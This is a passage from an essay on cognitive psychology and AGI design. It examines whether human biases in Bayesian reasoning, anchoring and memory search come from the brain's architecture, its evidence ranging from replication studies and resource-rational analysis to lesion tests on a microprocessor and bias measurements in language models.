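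Gigerenzer and Hoffrage concluded that earlier experimenters had presented information in the wrong form. A machine that multiplies Arabic numerals will produce garbage if it is fed Roman ones, but this does not mean it cannot multiply. In their view, people evolved to learn from events they had seen and could count, whereas percentages became common only in the nineteenth century.

The experiment is good evidence against the claim that people cannot reason in a Bayesian way at all. It is weaker evidence that they have a hidden talent for it, because counts also make the calculation easier. A student given counts needs only one addition and one division of whole numbers, while a student given percentages has to multiply several fractions first. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) describes a rival explanation,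 the nested-sets account, in which counts help because they make it obvious which group is part of which. For example, 8 women are among the 10 with cancer, who are among the 1,000. Anything else that makes this obvious should also help, and diagrams do. If this account is right, the benefit of counts can be explained without supposing that evolution gave the mind special machinery for frequencies.

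Natural frequencies help a lot, but most people still get the answer wrong, and the question matters to anyone who has had a positive test. Fenwick and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the share of correct answers rose from about 4 per cent with probabilities to about 24 per cent with natural frequencies.

The comparison with Roman numerals is also a weaker defence of the human mind than it looks. A calculator that cannot read them is still a good calculator, because hardly anyone wants to enter them. But modern medicine is full of percentages, and an AGI would have to deal with them. Even so, a pocket calculator does not beat people at this problem, because somebody has to tell it which numbers to multiply, and that is the part people find difficult. The students' most common mistake was to multiply the 1 per cent by the 80 per cent and stop, which gives 0.8 per cent and is about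 ten times too low. Others repeated the 80 per cent, which is about ten times too high. Both groups had misunderstood the problem, though in different ways, so faster multiplication would not have helped them.

### Which biases hold up

Psychologists have had trouble reproducing many of their findings, and a bias that nobody can reproduce needs no explanation. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. The classic errors of judgement replicated. People gave higher estimates of the height of Mount Everest or the population of Chicago after seeing a number that was far too high than after seeing one that was far too low. This effect, called anchoring, was larger than in the original study. The disease problem also replicated. People were more willing to sit through a football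 match in freezing weather if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free, although the money was gone whether or not they went. People who imagined walking in on a man as he threw three sixes guessed that he had been throwing for longer than did people who imagined him throwing two sixes and a three.

Two other effects failed completely. Pictures with an American flag in them did not make people more conservative, and a faint background of banknotes did not make them keener on the existing social order. Marcus's *Kluge* claims that people find cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile, but *Gary Marcus’s Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* notes that this finding has also failed to replicate. The pattern seems to be that experiments in which people handle numbers, chances and costs badly have mostly survived, while experiments in which a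 trivial cue changes their opinions or behaviour have often failed. A case against the human mind is therefore much stronger if it relies on the first kind of experiment rather than the second.

Broader replication projects have found that many psychology findings do not replicate, but that the classic biases again hold up well. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, replicated only 15 of 28 effects. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) replicated 94 per cent of the effects they tested from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 findings from 164 papers. About 49 per cent of the papers replicated, and the median effect, measured as a correlation, shrank from 0.25 to 0.10. The original papers date from 2009 to 2018, long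 after Kahneman and Tversky's best-known experiments, so the 49 per cent figure is a better guide to the reliability of newly reported biases than to that of anchoring or framing.

Recent repeats of older experiments have only partly confirmed their findings. Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, repeated 17 problems about mental accounting, the habit of sorting money into separate mental budgets and treating a pound in one as worth more than a pound in another. They found support for 11, mixed results for three and no support for the other three. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, tested the idea that people make worse decisions to avoid looking wasteful. They found support in two of three scenarios, with smaller effects than in the original study.

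A fair number of biases are therefore real, meaning that people reliably depart from the norm. But reliability doesn't show that a bias is a defect, just as the presence of an inverted retina in every vertebrate didn't settle whether the inversion was a mistake. A reliable bias may be a defect, an error that a better-made mind would avoid without using more resources. It may be a good rule applied in an environment it does not suit. Or it may be the best that a mind can do with little time and memory. The capability claim depends on at least some of the important biases being defects from the engineer's point of view, and the experiments that discover biases rarely show which of these explanations is correct.

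### Good rules in unusual places

Gerd Gigerenzer has long defended ecological rationality, the idea that one should judge a rule of thumb by how well it works in the surroundings where people use it. The belief that a coin is "due" to land tails after a run of heads is a good test, because it looks like a plain mistake: earlier tosses don't affect the next one. But people usually see short runs of events, and there the belief does have some basis. Five tosses can produce 32 possible sequences. Only three of them contain four heads in a row, while four contain three heads followed by a tail, so a person who remembers seeing the second pattern more often is remembering correctly.

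The gambler who bets on tails is still wrong, because how the next toss will land is a different question from which pattern turns up more often. The environment explains where the error comes from but does not justify it. An engineer would want a machine to treat the two questions separately, which seems a reasonable requirement.

In 2009 Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton made a stronger argument, which does not depend on limited brains at all. They argued that a rule which ignores information can predict better than one that uses all of it. The reason is a standard result in statistics. For any method of prediction,

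expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias here has a narrower meaning than in psychology. It is the error that would remain after averaging the method's predictions over many new samples of the same size. Variance is how much those predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation in the data that nobody can predict.

Suppose a shopkeeper who opened four weeks ago wants to predict next Tuesday's takings. Unknown to the shopkeeper, takings average £520 on Tuesdays and £500 a day over the whole week, and they vary around each weekday's average with a standard deviation of £60. Averaging the four Tuesdays so far gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of 60²/4 = 900. Averaging all 28 days gives an estimate that is off by £20 on average, but its variance is only about 129. Adding the squared bias of 400 gives an expected squared error of about 529, so the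 cruder method is more accurate. After sixteen weeks, the Tuesday average is the better choice because its variance has fallen to 225, while the cruder method's expected squared error is still about 432.

A machine with only four weeks of data should ignore weekdays too, so some human habits of throwing information away would be worth copying even with unlimited computing power. But Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument supports only people who use crude rules when they know little and give them up when they know more. It would not justify a shopkeeper who still ignored weekdays after several years. To defend a particular human bias in this way, a psychologist has to show that people's surroundings have the structure that the rule behind it exploits, and that people notice when that structure changes.

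### What a second of thought costs

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, defend biases on other grounds. Thinking takes time and effort that a person could spend on something else, so the right way to think is the one that gives the best results after subtracting its cost. In simplified notation, the best heuristic is

h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] },

where the choice is among all the heuristics h that a given brain can carry out. The first term is the expected value of the judgement or decision that the heuristic leads to. The second is the expected cost of reaching it, which depends on how long the heuristic takes (t), how much of the mind it ties up (ρ), and what those mental resources would be worth per unit of time if the person used them for something else (λ).

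Imagine that someone can answer a question by an exact method, which is right 95 per cent of the time and takes 10 seconds, or by a shortcut, which is right 85 per cent of the time and takes one second. Count a correct answer as worth 1. If a second costs 0.02, then

exact method: 0.95 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.75

shortcut: 0.85 − 1 × 0.02 = 0.83

and the shortcut is better. If a second costs only 0.002, the exact method scores 0.93 and the shortcut 0.848, so the exact method is better. The exact method buys an extra 0.10 of accuracy with nine extra seconds, so it is worth using whenever a second costs less than about 0.011. A person who is busy may be quite right to use the shortcut, while a computer that has time to spare, or that can run the exact method in a thousandth of a second, would be wrong to copy them.

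Lieder and Griffiths think that many well-known biases are shortcuts of this kind. Someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may take the second one without looking at the rest, because it never pays less than $5.50. A better gamble may be further down the list, but finding it takes effort. People also give too much weight to extreme outcomes, such as a plane crash or a lottery win. This may be a reasonable way to use limited attention, since extreme outcomes matter most if they happen. Lieder and Griffiths mention Marcus's book as one of several that concluded too soon that people are fundamentally irrational.

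If Lieder and Griffiths are right, that is a reason to think well of people, but a weaker reason to use the human mind as a template. Their standard comes from AI, where researchers call a program bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same hardware. This standard takes the hardware as given, which an engineer does not have to do. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that even if people's heuristics turned out to be perfect for brains like ours, one could still ask whether evolution should have given us better brains, and they leave that question for later research.

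An engineer could still copy something from the theory. An AGI would have a lot of computing power but not an infinite amount, so it would have to decide which problems deserve more of it. The shortcuts that suit a human brain might be useless to it, but it would need some ability to choose between quick and careful methods. People clearly have this ability, although it is not perfect. The usual complaint is that people think too little, but in simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most of a group of dots is moving, they gather too much evidence before they decide and could earn more by answering faster.

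Lieder and Griffiths also admit that their theory gives no reason to expect people to think well about everything. Evolution and experience can improve a way of thinking only where mistakes have consequences. Most people's ideas about astronomy or philosophy hardly affect their lives, so it may be resource-rational for these ideas to be shallow and confused. But people want AGI partly for science, and on such subjects the theory predicts that human habits of thought will involve little effort and be inaccurate.

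### Costs chosen after the fact

The obvious worry about resource rationality is that psychologists can use it to defend any behavior as rational. If someone uses the shortcut in the example above, a psychologist can say that their time must be worth more than 0.011 a second, and if they use the exact method, that it must be worth less.

Lieder and Griffiths accept that this is a danger, but reply that limits on speed and memory are real properties of brains, which researchers can measure separately, and that a model should predict results it was not built to fit. In the example, suppose an earlier experiment has established that this person loses 0.02 of the value of a correct answer for each second spent. If the experimenter now doubles the prize for a correct answer, the loss per second falls to 0.01 of that value. The exact method will then score 0.85 and the shortcut 0.84, so the person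 should switch to the exact method. If they don't, the model is wrong. This answer is good in principle but, as Lieder and Griffiths concede, researchers often have to estimate the penalties from the same behaviour they want to explain, and it is too early to know how resource-rational people really are.

Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, would prefer researchers to stop asking whether people are optimal. They reviewed experiments on simple perceptual judgements and found departures from the ideal in virtually every kind of task. They also revisited a study in which 17 people judged which way a striped pattern was tilted, over four sessions of 480 trials each. In 57 of the 68 sessions, people gave one of the two answers significantly too often, and each person's bias was fairly stable from day to day. Such biases can cancel out across a group, making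 the average look almost perfect even when hardly any individual is.

A habit of answering "clockwise" too often may not be a real defect, though it looks like one because it lowers accuracy and doesn't obviously save anything. One direction of tilt might produce a noisier signal in some people's brains, in which case an ideal observer with the same signals would also favor one answer.

Rahnev and Denison object to the whole debate because a theorist has too many things to adjust. A Bayesian model of a judgement has four components: how likely each possible object is to cause the sensation, how common the person expects each object to be, how bad each kind of mistake is, and the rule for choosing an answer from these. Whatever the other components are, some set of expectations about what is common will make the person's rule optimal, according to a known theorem. Judging the rule alone does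 not help either, because someone who closes their eyes and answers at random is following an optimal rule, given that they can't see anything. Rahnev and Denison conclude that optimality is meaningful only under specific assumptions, and that general statements about whether people are optimal are meaningless. They want psychologists to build models that specify all four components and then test each component in new experiments.

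This is good advice, and it counts equally against claims that psychology has proved the mind irrational and claims that it has proved the mind optimal. The engineer's question still makes sense, because the engineer can say what the machine is for, what hardware it will have and how much each kind of mistake would matter, which are the kind of specific assumptions that Rahnev and Denison ask for. A model of the separate components would also be more useful to an engineer than a verdict on the whole. If people misjudge tilt because of a noisy signal, the engineer needs a better camera, but if they do so because they repeat a favourite answer when unsure, the engineer can keep the human visual system and change the rule for choosing an answer.

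### Changing the task

A direct way to test whether an apparent mental limit is really a way of saving effort is to remove the benefit of saving effort. Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025) did this in *Beyond Suboptimality*, using a task from Yeon and Rahnev (2020). People look for half a second at 49 circles in four colours, with 16 circles in one colour and 11 in each of the others. They are then shown some of the colours and pick the one that was most common. Yeon and Rahnev had found that people behaved as if they remembered only their best guess at the most common colour. Someone who wrongly thought it was green, and then had to choose between white and red, would guess at random. This suggested that the mind keeps only a very simple summary of what it has seen.

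Lee and colleagues noticed that the most common colour had always been one of the options, so people had little reason to remember anything else. They added trials without it, and over three experiments they made information about the other colours more and more useful. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the model in which people keep only one colour did slightly better than its rivals, but the difference was too small to mean much. In the second, a model in which people keep the two most likely colours fitted best. In the third, the best model was one in which people keep information about all four. It seems that people had been able to do this all along but didn't when the information was less useful.

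This is better support for resource rationality than most, because the researchers changed the value of the information and found that people's behaviour changed accordingly, instead of choosing a cost to fit behaviour they had already observed. But the task involved judging coloured circles, so the result does not show that people who misread mammograms could do better if it were worth their while. The physicians in Eddy's report already had good reasons to want the right answer.

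*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) applies the same idea to giving up. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem at length before answering, and they carry on with some problems where people stop early. Stopping early may be reasonable, because the person may have judged that more work would not help. The paper points out that it is rational to continue only while the expected improvement from a little more work outweighs the effort and resources it takes. The models' persistence might be a strength or a waste of electricity. To find out which, the paper proposes giving a model randomly assigned amounts of computing for the same problem and testing whether more computing raises its chance of success.

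### People who make fewer errors

Keith Stanovich and Richard West found, as Sotala noted, that people with higher measured intelligence show less of certain biases, such as overconfidence. This counts against the view that the experimenters have simply chosen the wrong norm, because the most intelligent people would then have no particular reason to come closest to it. The finding fits the resource-rational view fairly well, since people with more mental capacity can presumably use more exact methods.

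But in seven studies published in 2008, Stanovich and West found that many other biases, including famous ones such as anchoring, framing and the sunk cost effect, had no relation to measured ability. Those studies mostly showed each person only one version of a problem, so participants usually had no obvious cue that their answers might be inconsistent. Able people may be good at avoiding a bias once they notice it, but no better than others at noticing it. If so, a machine with the same habits might go on making these errors even with a thousand times the memory, which is a more serious problem for the human template than any shortage of memory.

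That inference needs some caution because the students in these studies differed from one another much less than a person differs from a computer. A limit they all shared would not show up as a difference between them. The biases that do shrink with ability are also hard to interpret, because people who score well on intelligence tests have usually had more mathematics lessons. Stanovich and West's results are a reason to doubt that one explanation covers every bias, but they don't show how much of any bias would disappear with a bigger brain.

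Training and experience matter for the mammography problem, but medical training alone is not enough. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* cites a study in which 79 per cent of 160 gynaecologists failed to solve a problem of this type. The paper itself found fewer misconceptions among people with more clinical expertise and among those with more cognitive reflection, the tendency to question the first answer that comes to mind. Fenwick and colleagues report that people can learn to solve such problems and retain the skill, even when the problems use percentages. In a study they have not yet published, people with mathematical training, who have the same kind of brain as the physicians who answered 70 or 80 per cent, reached high accuracy on difficult versions without natural frequencies.

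## Whether a flaw belongs to the architecture

People can learn to avoid the physicians' mistake about mammograms, so it is not a fixed property of human brains, though the architecture may help explain why the mistake is so common and takes so much training to correct. The capability claim depends on this distinction, because an engineer can copy an architecture without copying what any particular person learned with it.

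Errors of judgement can come from the mind's fixed architecture, from what a person has learned, or from how an experimenter poses the task. Similarly, when a satnav sends a driver down a closed road, the route-finding program may be faulty, the map may be out of date, or the driver may have typed the wrong address. Only a fault in the program would give another firm a reason not to copy it. To support the second premise of the capability argument, psychologists have to show that the errors come from the architecture.

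### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about how the mind represents the things people picture in their heads. Some thought it holds something like a picture, a grid of points with colours and brightnesses. Others thought it holds propositions, abstract statements such as "the lamp is left of the sofa". Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural experiments could never settle the question, because they always test a representation together with the processes that work on it. A theorist who is free to choose the processes can get the same behaviour from either representation.

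The proof is short. Suppose that a mind encodes a stimulus S by a process E, transforms the result by a process T, and turns that into a response by a process D, so the response is D(T(E(S))). Now take a rival kind of representation, and let f be a function that translates every representation of the first kind into a different one of the second kind. Because f never gives two representations the same translation, a function f⁻¹ can translate back. Define

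E* = f ∘ E, T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹, D* = D ∘ f⁻¹.

The translations cancel, so D*(T*(E*(S))) = D(T(E(S))), and the rival theory predicts the same response to every stimulus as the original. It also predicts the same reaction times if its processes run fast enough to make up for the extra translation.

Anderson's example was an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. They take longer the further it is tilted, which suggests that they turn a mental picture until it is upright. But a program could store the letter R as a list of statements about its lines, including one that gives its angle, and change that angle in small steps. If each step is 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 60 degrees takes six steps whether the mind turns a picture or changes a number. Changing the number in steps seems contrived, since a program could set it to zero at once.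 Anderson replied that turning a picture slowly is just as arbitrary.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem does not support these conclusions. One fallacy he listed was that propositional models deserve as much credit as image models because they can account for the same data. Anderson's paper partly answers this objection, since it argues that a representation yields no predictions without assumptions about processes, so credit for a successful prediction belongs to the representation and the assumptions together. That is fair, but the combination that made the prediction still deserves more credit than one adjusted afterwards to match it.

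Anderson still saw a use for behavioural experiments, since they can refute a model and every model equivalent to it. But equivalent models are a problem for an engineer, though perhaps not for a psychologist, because they behave alike only while nobody changes anything. An engineer who copies a mind will want to change a good deal, starting with the hardware.

### Searching a short list

A famous experiment on memory has this problem. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise up to six digits, showed them a test digit, and timed how long they took to indicate whether it was one of the six. Baylor University's *Searching Short-Term Memory* gives the result as

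response time = 400 ms + 38 ms × number of digits,

which is 438 milliseconds for one digit and 590 for five. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time. Corbin and Marquer (2023), in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, explain why he also thought that people always go on to the end of the list. Someone who stopped at a match would check only about half the list on average before answering yes, so response times for yes should rise about half as steeply as those for no. In fact they rose equally steeply.

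Sternberg's straight line does not show that people search one digit at a time. If they did, and kept searching after finding a match, that would look like a flaw in the architecture, because a computer could compare all the digits at once and would not need to continue after a match.

A cottage has a generator that can run one kettle at full power, boiling it in three minutes. Boiling five kettles one after another takes 15 minutes. Boiling all five at once also takes 15 minutes, because each gets a fifth of the power. A visitor who knows only how long it takes to boil any given number of kettles can't tell which method the owner uses.

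Psychologists call a system like the five kettles plugged in together a parallel system with limited capacity. *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) recounts how several psychologists, including Townsend, realised around 1970 that such a system could produce Sternberg's line. It can do so even if the comparisons vary randomly in length. Suppose k comparisons are still running and each finishes at an average rate of v/k per millisecond. Together they finish at a rate of k × v/k = v, so the average wait for the next one to finish is 1/v, however many are left. Comparing all n digits therefore takes n/v on average. Plotted against n, this is a straight line, with a slope of 38 milliseconds per digit if 1/v is 38 milliseconds. A one-by-one search in which each comparison finishes at rate v would have the same average time and the same spread around it.

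Sternberg's data did rule out one kind of parallel search, in which every comparison runs as fast in company as it would alone. If each takes m milliseconds on average and finishes at random in the same way, the average time to complete all of them is

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

The second digit adds m/2 to the predicted response time but the sixth adds only m/6, so the curve should flatten. Sternberg's curve rose in a straight line instead, which according to Townsend mainly shows that capacity is limited.

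An engineer would draw different conclusions from the two remaining explanations. If people search one digit at a time, the slowness comes from how human memory is organised, and a copy would still search one digit at a time on faster hardware. If people search in parallel with too little capacity, the organisation is fine and the engineer only has to add capacity.

Townsend recommends experiments that slow individual comparisons separately. In the cottage, two kettles take six minutes to boil, whether the owner boils them one after the other or runs both at half power. If the owner puts twice as much water in one of them, boiling them in turn takes nine minutes, but boiling them together takes 12, because the fuller kettle needs that long at half power. With twice as much water in both, either method takes 12 minutes. The two delays add up when the kettles boil in turn, but the second delay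 adds no time when they boil together. Psychologists can do much the same by making particular remembered items harder to tell apart from the test item.

Even this test assumes that the fuller kettle doesn't get all the power once the other has boiled. If it does, the pair takes nine minutes, the same as if the owner had boiled them in turn. Townsend accepts that every method has assumptions and advises researchers to combine several methods. Experiments of this kind, on very few people, have since pointed to one-by-one search in some people and parallel search in others, and some people seemed to switch when they had to wait longer for the test item. Sternberg was still defending one-by-one search about fifty years after the original experiment. But if people do switch, searching one item at a time is at least partly a strategy, and an engineer could copy the memory without the strategy.

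### Standard methods on a known machine

Anderson made one exception to his argument, for "decisive physiological data". Seeing a brain working on pictures would settle the dispute, but he thought this unlikely. The evidence available in 1978 was too indirect, since knowing that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks does not show how it stores a scene.

Neuroscientists now have much better instruments, but they also need methods of analysis that can turn recordings into an explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the usual methods on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers already understand completely. It powered the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers. Using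 an accurate simulation, Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor at once, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons of a human brain.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a test that copied the way neuroscientists study brain damage. The researchers disabled each of a chip's 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

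| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) None of the chip's transistors is specific to Donkey Kong. They make up simple circuits such as adders, and a game fails if it needs a broken circuit when it starts. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might still conclude that some of the 186 were Donkey Kong transistors.

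The other methods also found real patterns that were easy to misread. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined directly helped set it. Different regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves but were only by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence correctly detected that the chip's registers, small stores for numbers, affect its accumulator, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. None of the methods revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions, which an engineering student would want to know. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell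 us about how to study the brain*, that his field has the same problem, since it can link functions to areas without understanding how the brain computes.

Jonas and Kording agree that a brain differs from a microprocessor. Neurons, they note, are noisier than transistors, have far more inputs and do far more in parallel, and nobody designed them. But they argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand than the brain. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes a fairer test, using networks of simple units whose connections change as the network learns. Such a network is more like a brain than a chip is, and researchers can still observe and alter every part of it.

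Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, ran such a test on a small network they had evolved to play Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, against 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. When they silenced one unit, the score hardly changed. When they cut only that unit's connection to itself, the score fell more than after any other single cut, even though silencing the unit also removes that connection. Presumably the unit did harm when it stayed active without that connection. Fakhar and Hilgetag then disabled many combinations of units and averaged each unit's contribution across them. By this measure, the same unit was the most important in the network.

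So lesions can mislead in a learned network too, and better experiments can correct some of the mistakes. But nobody could do such experiments on people, because they involve damaging the same brain in hundreds of ways and restoring it each time. The problem may also be less severe in brains. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that some differences between brains and artificial networks may make it harder to assign functions to particular parts of a network than to parts of a brain.

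*From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies by arguing that their main contribution has been to show which abilities can be lost separately, not where in the brain they are. If one patient can recognise faces but not read, and another can read but not recognise faces, the two abilities probably depend on different components. This inference is reasonable, but the chip gives reason for caution here too. Breaking one transistor can stop Donkey Kong and leave Space Invaders running, even though the chip has no separate component for either game.

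Even a perfect understanding of an adult brain might leave the second premise unsettled, because learning also changes the brain. Most people who can read use much the same patch of cortex to recognise written words, but writing is far too recent for that patch to have evolved for reading. If neuroscientists found the circuit that makes people anchor on irrelevant numbers, they would know how an adult brain produces the error, but not whether someone raised differently would have the same circuit. They would need to change what a brain experiences and see whether the circuit still develops.

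### Innate programs or a general learner

Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two views of how much of the mind is innate. On the evolved modularity view, which the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made influential, the mind is "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs" for problems such as recognising faces, finding food or choosing a mate. Learning mostly adjusts these programs and supplies them with data. On the universal-learning view, which Cannell favours, almost all of the mind's programs are learned. The innate parts are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout of the brain and a small library of simple circuits.

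Cannell argues that the genome is too small to specify every connection in the part of the human cortex that first receives signals from the eyes, which contains about 200 million neurons. The genome can specify a simple repeating pattern, and experience can shape the remaining details. But this argument is not decisive, because a short genetic recipe could still build in some useful or harmful tendencies.

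Areas of the cortex have the same locations and functions from person to person, which Cannell admits seems to strongly favour evolved modules. But a general learner might show the same regularity if each area always received the same kind of input. The area at the back of the head might process vision only because the nerves from the eyes lead there.

In 2000 Sharma and colleagues tested this idea by rerouting signals from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The auditory cortex developed the kinds of feature detectors typical of visual cortex, and the animals could use it to see. Something similar seems to happen in some blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes. Brain scans that Thaler and colleagues published in 2011 showed that they process the echoes largely in what would normally be visual cortex.

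These experiments are good evidence that the input to a part of the cortex has a large influence on what it does, but weaker evidence for the universal-learning view as a whole. The rewired cortex did not work as well as normal visual cortex. Cannell suggests the crude surgery may be to blame, but the result would also fit if auditory cortex had some innate specialisation for sound. The ferret experiment was also about the senses, so it shows little about how people reason, and even less about the older parts of the brain that provide rewards and any innate social drives. Cannell himself counts the reward machinery as innate.

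He also cites the success of deep learning, which shows that large artificial networks can use general-purpose learning to acquire abilities that people once thought needed special machinery. Children may not acquire these abilities in the same way, however. Language models need vastly more words than a child ever hears, which suggests that children start with some advantage.

If Cannell is right, most biases are learned habits, or occur because people have not had the time or motivation to learn better methods. Anchoring could be such a habit. The numbers people hear before they make an estimate are usually relevant. A price tag is evidence of what a coat is worth, and a colleague's guess is evidence of how long a job will take. Someone who has learned from thousands of such cases to start from the number they are given will also do so when an experimenter gives them a useless one. If anchoring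 is learned this way, an engineer could copy the learning system, give it different experience and get a mind without the bias.

Evidence for innate modules can often be explained this way too. In *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, a Less Wrong discussion in which Cannell took part, one commenter argued that intelligence must be modular because of results from the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. They often fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but do well when a rule with the same logic is about something familiar, such as who in a bar is old enough to drink. An innate program for catching cheats would produce this pattern, but so would a general learner that has had much more practice with social rules than with abstract ones. This is Anderson's problem on a larger scale, and distinguishing the two explanations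 requires varying people's practice rather than collecting more examples of the puzzle.

Even if a bias is learned, the architecture may still contribute to it, because what a person learns depends on their learning rules and rewards as well as their experience. If people with very different upbringings all picked up the same bad habit and kept it despite years of evidence against it, their architecture would be partly responsible. The mammogram problem is a mild example, since decades of ordinary life evidently do not teach most people how to solve it. A machine that worked out the right method from a few dozen patients would be a better template in that respect. To separate the effects of architecture from those of experience, researchers would ideally give the same experience to minds with different architectures.

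### Biases in language models

Language models are the closest thing so far to that experiment. A language model is an artificial neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. It has no hippocampus and no evolutionary history of avoiding predators, but it learns mostly from human writing. Researchers have found many human biases in such models, including framing effects. For example, a model may choose a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate over one with a 10 per cent death rate.

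Developers usually train these models in at least two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous quantity of text. In finetuning, it learns from a much smaller set of instructions and good responses to them. Earlier research had found stronger biases in finetuned models than in pretrained ones, which suggested that finetuning might cause them. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether finetuning creates the biases or only brings out ones already present after pretraining.

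They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions, Tulu-2 and Flan. They ran each finetuning three times with different random settings to see how much the results varied by chance. They then tested the finetuned models for 32 biases by comparing each model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a loaded one. In the anchoring test, the neutral version asks what percentage of something the model would allocate to a purpose, while the loaded version first asks whether it would allocate more than 74 per cent. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model errs in the direction that people usually do.

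Itzhak and colleagues found that models had more similar bias scores when they shared the same pretraining than when they were finetuned on the same instructions, which is evidence against the instructions being the main source of the biases. They measured similarity with a silhouette score, which is close to 1 when the members of each group are much more like one another than like outsiders, and close to 0 when the grouping makes no difference. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, by instructions 0.028, and at random 0.014. The pattern was the same in versions of two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, that other people had finetuned.

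Pretraining therefore mattered more than finetuning, but 0.104 is still a low score, and much of the variation between models had some other cause. The models also did not always reproduce human biases. One test used logically valid arguments to measure belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Both models scored close to zero before finetuning. In their original finetuned versions, T5 scored 0.50, but OLMo scored −0.32, a substantial error in the opposite direction from the human one. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instructions, most models based on T5 still scored positive and most based on OLMo still scored negative.

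The experiment does not separate the effects of architecture from those of training text. "Pretraining" here covers everything that happened before finetuning, and OLMo and T5 differ in both network design and the text they learned from, so either could explain why their biases differ. A better test would vary the network and the text separately. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on several collections of text, but decided it would cost too much. Their models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not apply to the best current models.

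Even so, the human biases in such models show that a system can have these biases without having the human brain's architecture or evolutionary history. Psychologists therefore can't infer that a bias is part of that architecture merely because nearly everyone has it. People also learn from what others say and write, and may pick up some biases that way.

But this does not show that people learn their biases. Framing effects might come from innate machinery in human brains, get into human writing, and pass from there into language models. In that case, examining the models would not explain why people show these effects. A more revealing experiment would train a model on data from which researchers had removed all signs of a bias. If the model developed the bias anyway, that would suggest that a learner can acquire it without copying anyone, and perhaps that people do too. If the model did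 not develop it, the bias in ordinary models probably comes from human writing, and we would still not know how it got there.

Engineers can't count on eliminating human biases by abandoning the human architecture, because a machine with a completely different design may pick them up from its training data. Changing the data may do more good than changing the design. Itzhak and colleagues suggest tracking a model's biases throughout pretraining and leaving out the examples that cause them. Psychologists can't control what a child hears to the same degree, which is one reason the origins of the same biases are much harder to establish in people.

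## The brain's physical limits and the machines that do without them

The third premise of the capability argument is that engineers can build something better than the human architecture. Without this premise, a flaw in that architecture is no reason not to copy it. The usual case for the premise starts with the brain's physical limits, because they are easy to measure and computers easily beat most of them. But a copy of the mind need not run on neurons. A limit is therefore a reason not to copy the brain's algorithm (the procedures by which it learns and thinks) only if it comes from the algorithm itself, rather than from the brain's material or the constraints that evolution worked under.

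A rough way to tell which of the mind's limits belong to its algorithm is to imagine a whole brain emulation that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and has all the memory and electricity it could use. Limits that disappeared would have come from the brain's material or from the conditions our ancestors lived in, such as a shortage of food, while those that remained would be part of the algorithm, and engineers would copy them with it.

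### Slow parts

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a comparison of brains and computers from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. In one second, a brain therefore can't do much more than a hundred operations in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. It makes up for this by doing an enormous number of operations at once, but that doesn't help when each step of a calculation depends on the one before.

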